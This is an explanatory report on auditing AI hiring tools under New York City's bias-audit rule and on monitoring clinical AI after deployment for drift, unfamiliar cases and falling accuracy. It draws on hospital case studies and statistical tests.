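| Has used it and has enough cases | Its own historical data, or pooled data to which it has contributed |

The rule sets no minimum number of cases and no minimum share of a pool that must come from the employer relying on it. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), auditors may also exclude some historical data, such as a particular period, if they disclose the exclusion.

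Like any average, a pooled ratio can hide a problem at one employer. Suppose two employers use the same tool with different cut-off scores.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| **Pooled** | **540 of 1,100** | **520 of 1,100** | **0.96** |

Employer B could publish the 0.96 and comply with the rule. Pooling can also create a difference that exists at neither employer. If one employer selects half of its applicants and the other a tenth, and most women apply to the second, the pooled ratio for women will be low even though each employer selects men and women at the same rate.

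The case for pooling is that small employers have too few applicants to measure a ratio precisely. Employer B's own figure of 0.50 has a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 0.8. An auditor could publish both the pooled figure and the employer's own figure with its interval.

### What employers have published

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, but readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. Another 16% used test data. In some of those, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the ratios contained no information about the tool.

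Missing information on race and sex was another weakness, affecting 83% of the audits. The city's example leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all of them were Black and the tool selected none, the impact ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. That assumption is extreme. Under similar assumptions, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. The figure was 28% when they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex.

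Most employers appear to have published nothing. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers advertising jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

These figures do not measure how many employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that replace human judgement or outweigh every other factor, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer had to post one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

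Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in these reports were below 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio that low in 53% of audits. These figures are closer than they look because a full audit contains 23 ratios. If each had a nine-in-386 chance of being low, about 40% of audits would have at least one low ratio. The published reports are also a selected sample. Wright and colleagues cite auditors who said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold low ratios, which could be used against them in court.

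The city has done little to find missing or faulty reports. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to its 311 hotline never reached the responsible department.

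The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It will train staff to handle complaints and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. A demonstration could help the department check an employer's claim that the law does not cover its tool, which the students could not do from a website.

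## Detecting unfamiliar cases and falling accuracy after deployment

New York City requires a bias audit of a hiring tool every year, but the mix of applicants can change within weeks. Monitoring means checking a system between audits, while people are using it. Monitoring can track the system's inputs, its outputs, or the confirmed outcomes that show whether those outputs were right.

| What the monitor watches | How soon it can warn | What it misses |
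|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as patients' ages or the brightness of X-rays | As soon as enough new cases arrive, often days or weeks | Changes in how inputs relate to outcomes. It also raises alarms about harmless changes. |
| Outputs, such as the share of images flagged as urgent | About as soon | Extra misses and extra false alarms that cancel out |
| Confirmed outcomes, such as diagnoses or repaid loans | Only after someone confirms them, which can take years | Cases whose outcome nobody records |

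Measuring accuracy directly requires outcomes, which often arrive late or never. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes testing first for a shift in the data. If the data have shifted, the hospital tests whether accuracy has fallen by more than a preset amount, and then looks for the patients affected. This saves expert time, but if the first test covers only inputs, it will miss a fall in accuracy that happens while the inputs stay the same.

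### A two-sample test on inputs

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two batches of cases would be if both came from the same distribution. The invented clinic could run one on its X-rays every week:

1. The clinic sets aside a reference batch, such as 2,000 images from the period when it first tested the software.
2. A program reduces each image to a number, such as its average brightness.
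3. The program finds the brightness at which the two batches differ most. If 30% of the reference images but 55% of this week's are darker than that, the gap is 0.25. This is the statistic of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test.
4. The program raises an alarm if chance would produce so large a gap less than 5% of the time. With 200 new images, any gap above about 0.10 is enough.

False alarms accumulate when a hospital runs many such tests. If it tests 14 independent features every day at the 5% level, it has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm each day. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes false alarms rarer but real changes harder to detect.

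Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms over 30 simulated days on census data with 14 features and no drift. The population stability index, a common measure in credit scoring, sorts each feature's values into ten bins and compares the share of cases in each bin with the share in the reference data. It raised a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 cases, on about 12 days with batches of 150 and on none with batches of 300. When only 50 cases are spread over ten bins, the shares vary considerably by chance. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test averaged fewer than 0.5 days with false alarms out of 30 at every batch size.

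A low false-alarm rate means little without the detection rate. When Singh shifted people's ages, the KS test detected the drift on up to 90% of the affected days. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares all features at once, also had few false alarms but detected almost nothing at its default settings. Singh's tables give identical counts with and without the Bonferroni correction, although Singh writes that it reduced false alarms substantially.

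*KAISEN* (2026), a study of audits for clinical risk models, injected drift into 48 simulated runs and tried three alarm thresholds. Stricter thresholds gave fewer false alarms but took longer to detect the drift, and none of the three caught it in every run. The average delay leaves out runs in which the alarm never sounded, so it makes strict thresholds look faster than they are. *KAISEN* recommends no default threshold because the right one depends on the harm of a delay and the cost of checking a false alarm.

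### A score for each case

A two-sample test can show that a batch has changed but not which images to distrust. For that, a monitor needs an out-of-distribution score for each case. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, calculated one for 898 past chest X-rays from a British hospital group:

1. A general-purpose image model converted each X-ray into a long list of numbers describing its appearance.
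2. A statistical method condensed each list to 27 numbers that kept 88% of the variation.
3. A program measured each image's distance from the average image, allowing for how much the 27 numbers normally vary.
4. The program flagged every image whose distance exceeded a threshold.

The program flagged 78 images, or 8.7%. The researchers set the threshold slightly above the distance that 90% of the same images fell below. This method would flag a little under 10% of almost any collection, so the share is a poor measure of how unusual the images were. If most of the images came from portable machines, the average image would resemble a portable one, and portable images would be scored as normal. A threshold taken from an earlier reference set would avoid both problems.

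Most of the flagged images were unusual in some way, such as poor positioning, an implant or an artefact. Luis and colleagues reported the share as 90%, though their breakdown covers 66 images, which would be 85%. They did not measure whether the diagnostic software made more errors on these images, and an unusual X-ray, such as one showing a pacemaker, can still be easy to read.

They also monitored outputs, using charts that add up the evidence that a product has started to report a finding too often or too rarely. They set each chart to a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Four findings across two products triggered an alarm, but the researchers ran many charts without correcting for how many they ran, so some of these alarms may be due to chance. The study was a simulation on past images, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform. At a second hospital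 group, the platform deleted the raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them.

### Expert review of a random sample

Experts can measure accuracy in use by reviewing a random sample of recent cases. Suppose the X-ray software's error rate was 5% when the clinic bought it, and the clinic wants to notice if it reaches 10%. Radiologists read a random sample of recent images and count the software's errors. The clinic sets the alarm at the smallest error count that the software would reach or exceed less than 5% of the time if its error rate were still 5%.

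| Images reviewed | Errors that trigger the alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 5% error | Chance of an alarm at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 3.8% | 38% |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8% | 55% |
| 200 | 16 | 4.4% | 86% |

The clinic needs about 170 images for an 80% chance of noticing the rise, assuming it knows the old rate exactly. If it has only an estimate from an earlier sample of the same size, each sample needs about 340 images.

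If radiologists review 20 images a week, they need ten weeks to review a sample of 200. In that time, a clinic that takes 200 X-rays a week would run 2,000 images through the software, which would make about 100 more errors than at its old error rate. With five such reviews a year, the clinic also has about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm in that year.

Rarer errors require larger samples to detect. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that software reports as normal without a human reader. If the software has been missing something on 1% of these X-rays, the hospital would need to review roughly 900 to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 2%.

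The reviewers should not see the software's answer before giving their own. In the British study, readers accepted or rejected the software's findings in ten sessions over three months. Their agreement with the software stayed level at one hospital group and rose at the other. Without confirmed diagnoses, nobody can tell whether readers at the second group had learned when to trust the software or had stopped checking it carefully.

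### When detection cannot be learned

A per-case detector usually learns from familiar cases alone, because nobody can collect every kind of unfamiliar case in advance. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) worked out when such learning is possible. They start with a set of possible situations. In each situation, familiar cases come from one distribution and unfamiliar cases from another, mixed in unknown proportions. They call detection learnable if a single training method approaches the best detector of its type as the training data grow, at a guaranteed rate that holds for every situation in the set.

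They proved that detection is not learnable under either of these sets of conditions:

- **Some inputs could be either.** The set includes a situation in which the two distributions overlap, and the type of detector is flexible enough to make practically no errors on familiar cases alone, or on unfamiliar cases alone.
- **No inputs could be both, but the set includes every such situation.** For each input, some detector of the type would reject it as unfamiliar. The type has limited flexibility (a finite "VC dimension"), and there is no upper limit on how many different inputs its detectors can accept.

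When familiar and unfamiliar images can look alike, a blurred X-ray might come from a familiar machine or a new one. The best decision depends on how common the new machine's images are, which the training data cannot show. Even when the two kinds never look alike, a finite training set has gaps, and an image that falls into one may be a familiar kind that the sample missed or an unfamiliar kind.

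The theorems rule out a detector that works everywhere, but Fang and colleagues also show that detection can be learnable when familiar and unfamiliar images differ clearly in subject and style. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the analysis to AUROC. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability so that the amount of training data needed can vary without limit between situations. Detection then becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is at least some minimum distance from every familiar one, though a lack of overlap alone is still not enough. The paper suggests that practical detectors may succeed because real data often have such properties.

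A detector for unfamiliar cases is a reasonable safeguard against a knee X-ray sent to chest software. Portable chest X-rays look much more like images from fixed machines than knee X-rays do, so a hospital would need to test the detector on them before relying on it. Often, the hospital could instead read the X-ray machine's model from the image file, without using machine learning.

### Accuracy without right answers

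*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without correct answers from the new setting, no method can estimate a classifier's accuracy there under every kind of shift. Suppose an analyst knows the full distribution of inputs and correct answers in the old setting, but only the distribution of inputs in the new one. If the classifier could be any classifier, the analyst can determine its new accuracy only if these facts, together with assumptions about the shift, leave just one possible relation between inputs and correct answers in the new setting.

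Suppose the X-ray software flags an image whenever it shows haze. At the old hospital, 100 of 1,000 patients had an urgent finding. The software flagged 90 of them and 90 of the other 900, so its error rate was 10%. At a new hospital, it flags 500 of 1,000 patients, and this increase could have at least two explanations.

| What changed | Wrong among 500 flagged | Wrong among 500 not flagged | Error rate |
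|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent findings are more common but cause haze as often as before (label shift) | 50 | 50 | 10% |
| Haze is more common but indicates an urgent finding as often as before (covariate shift) | 250 | 6 | 26% |

The new hospital's inputs and outputs are the same under both explanations, so monitoring them could not show which explanation is correct. Radiologists probably could find out by checking 20 flagged images, because they would expect two errors under the first explanation and ten under the second.

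Garg and colleagues also offer a practical way to estimate the error rate on new cases. Using old cases with known answers, the analyst finds the confidence level below which the share of cases equals the error rate. If the software was wrong on 5% of old images, the analyst picks the level that 5% of them fell below. If 12% of new images fall below that level, their estimated error rate is 12%. On benchmarks from 2022 and earlier, with networks such as DenseNet-121, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of previous methods. The method will fail if a new machine causes the software to give wrong answers with high confidence.

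### What monitors have caught in hospitals

Some problems that monitors find are simple breakdowns. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the Mayo Clinic's monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. One algorithm's weekly runs fell to zero because staff had changed the description of a type of scan and the routing system no longer recognised it. The monitors also raise an alert whenever a new scanner model appears.

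Another algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, crashed repeatedly on scans from a new type of CT machine. Staff reported individual crashes but found the cause only at the annual review in 2024, after failures had been rising for much of the year. The new machines often produced larger images and thinner slices than the algorithm could process. When the algorithm failed, specialists took a median of 44 minutes to do the work instead of 19. Mayo stopped sending it such images and began developing a new model. Cook and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate. The crashes were also easier to notice than a plausible wrong answer would have been.

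A standard record of each use of a model can reveal predictions that are plausible but wrong. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, tested such a record, which includes the model's inputs, its output and, where possible, the outcome, on an AI system that predicts organ failure in intensive care in Bern, Switzerland. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate blood test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned that doctors order fewer tests when they are not worried.

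The system's developers had looked for this problem before deployment and found only a minor effect. But the problem is worst when lactate or blood pressure readings are missing, and their test left out those cases, which monitoring later included.

The same monitoring also produced a probable false alarm. The gap in AUROC between men and women briefly crossed a warning threshold, but the researchers attribute this to small numbers of patients in each 18-day period.

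**Inputs that changed while accuracy did not**

A drift alarm does not mean that accuracy has fallen. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from the same Ontario hospitals that tested four classifiers in 2022. A drift detector registered the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, while the AUROC of an older classifier from the TorchXRayVision collection hardly changed. That AUROC was an average over 14 findings, and the researchers' other experiments showed that such averages can hide changes in individual findings.

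The detector also needed many images. When the researchers artificially raised the proportion of men, 500 images were never enough to detect the change, and 4,000 were enough only once the increase reached 40%. These hospitals take about five weeks to produce 4,000 images.

Noori and colleagues describe another case, at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation that uses a model to predict hospital admissions. In March 2023, Clalit switched to a new kit for one blood test, and its monitor flagged the changed results in mid-2023. In a simulation of the following 18 months, only about 1% of patients' risk scores changed by more than one percentage point because of the switch. The analysis did not measure accuracy, but such a small change is unlikely to have affected it much.

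**Accuracy that fell, perhaps without a change in inputs**

Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York use an Epic model to predict which patients will miss appointments. The model's AUROC was 0.646 overall but fell by as much as 0.084 during severe weather. A storm can keep a patient at home without changing anything in the record the model used. Monitoring the model's inputs would probably have missed this drop, although Noori and colleagues report no direct test of whether the inputs also changed.

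The overall AUROC also did not reveal the model's failure on evening appointments, which made up 0.07% of the total. Patients missed 58.5% of these appointments, while the model predicted they would miss 31.7%. More than 40% of evening appointments were for women's health, compared with 6% at other times, so these patients differed from most of those the model handled.

### ECRI's work with the FDA

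Each of these hospitals or health systems could see only its own cases. In November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, head of the US patient safety non-profit ECRI, said the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of measuring how AI devices perform across hospitals over time. He said ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part, but gave no timetable, contract value or names of participants (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026).

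ECRI has also extended its network for reporting problems with medical devices to AI and has begun to receive reports. These can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to measure but, like recall counts, cannot provide an error rate. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that reporting rates for medical devices are typically low. A shared measurement system could provide error rates if hospitals recorded confirmed outcomes and the number of uses in the same way.

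Schabacker also asked who in a hospital has the authority to take a device offline. A monitor protects patients only if its alarm goes to someone who can act on it.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI raised the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists three possible parts of such monitoring: repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review samples of real use, and watching for drift.

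A premarket test measures a system's performance at only one point in time. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that many of the most important behaviours of AI systems appear only after deployment, when data shift, users adapt and people find new uses. Monitoring can also cover rarer cases than any affordable test. If 500 clinics each took 200 X-rays a week, a type of image that occurs once in 10,000 would appear about ten times a week. A premarket test with 1,000 images would probably contain none. Longer testing also delays products that may help patients.

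The objection is that monitoring finds errors only after people have been exposed to them. If the software's error rate rose from 5% to 10% at all 500 clinics, it would make 5,000 additional errors every week. The clinics could notice the rise within days by pooling their reviews. But if it occurred at only one clinic, it would barely move the pooled average, and that clinic would still need about ten weeks to detect it through its own review. Noticing a fault also doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed. Waymo's school-bus incidents, for example, continued after its software update.

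Monitoring also depends on someone recording outcomes. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Noori and colleagues warn that developers could reduce the number of recorded harms by narrowing what they log. The system can also affect the records used to judge it. In Bern, doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of ordinary moments, although the patients' decline may have prompted both the alarm and the test.

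The trade-off is easiest to defend when someone independently checks every output soon enough to correct mistakes, as when a radiologist reads every X-ray that software has sorted. It is hardest to defend for software that reports X-rays as normal on its own, because nobody may look again at an X-ray it wrongly cleared until the patient becomes ill.

Even a good monitoring plan is a poor reason to skip tests on subgroups the maker already knows about. The X-ray company could test its software on 500 old portable images without exposing any patient to an error. If it relied on monitoring instead, the clinic would discover the 40% error rate through errors on its own patients.
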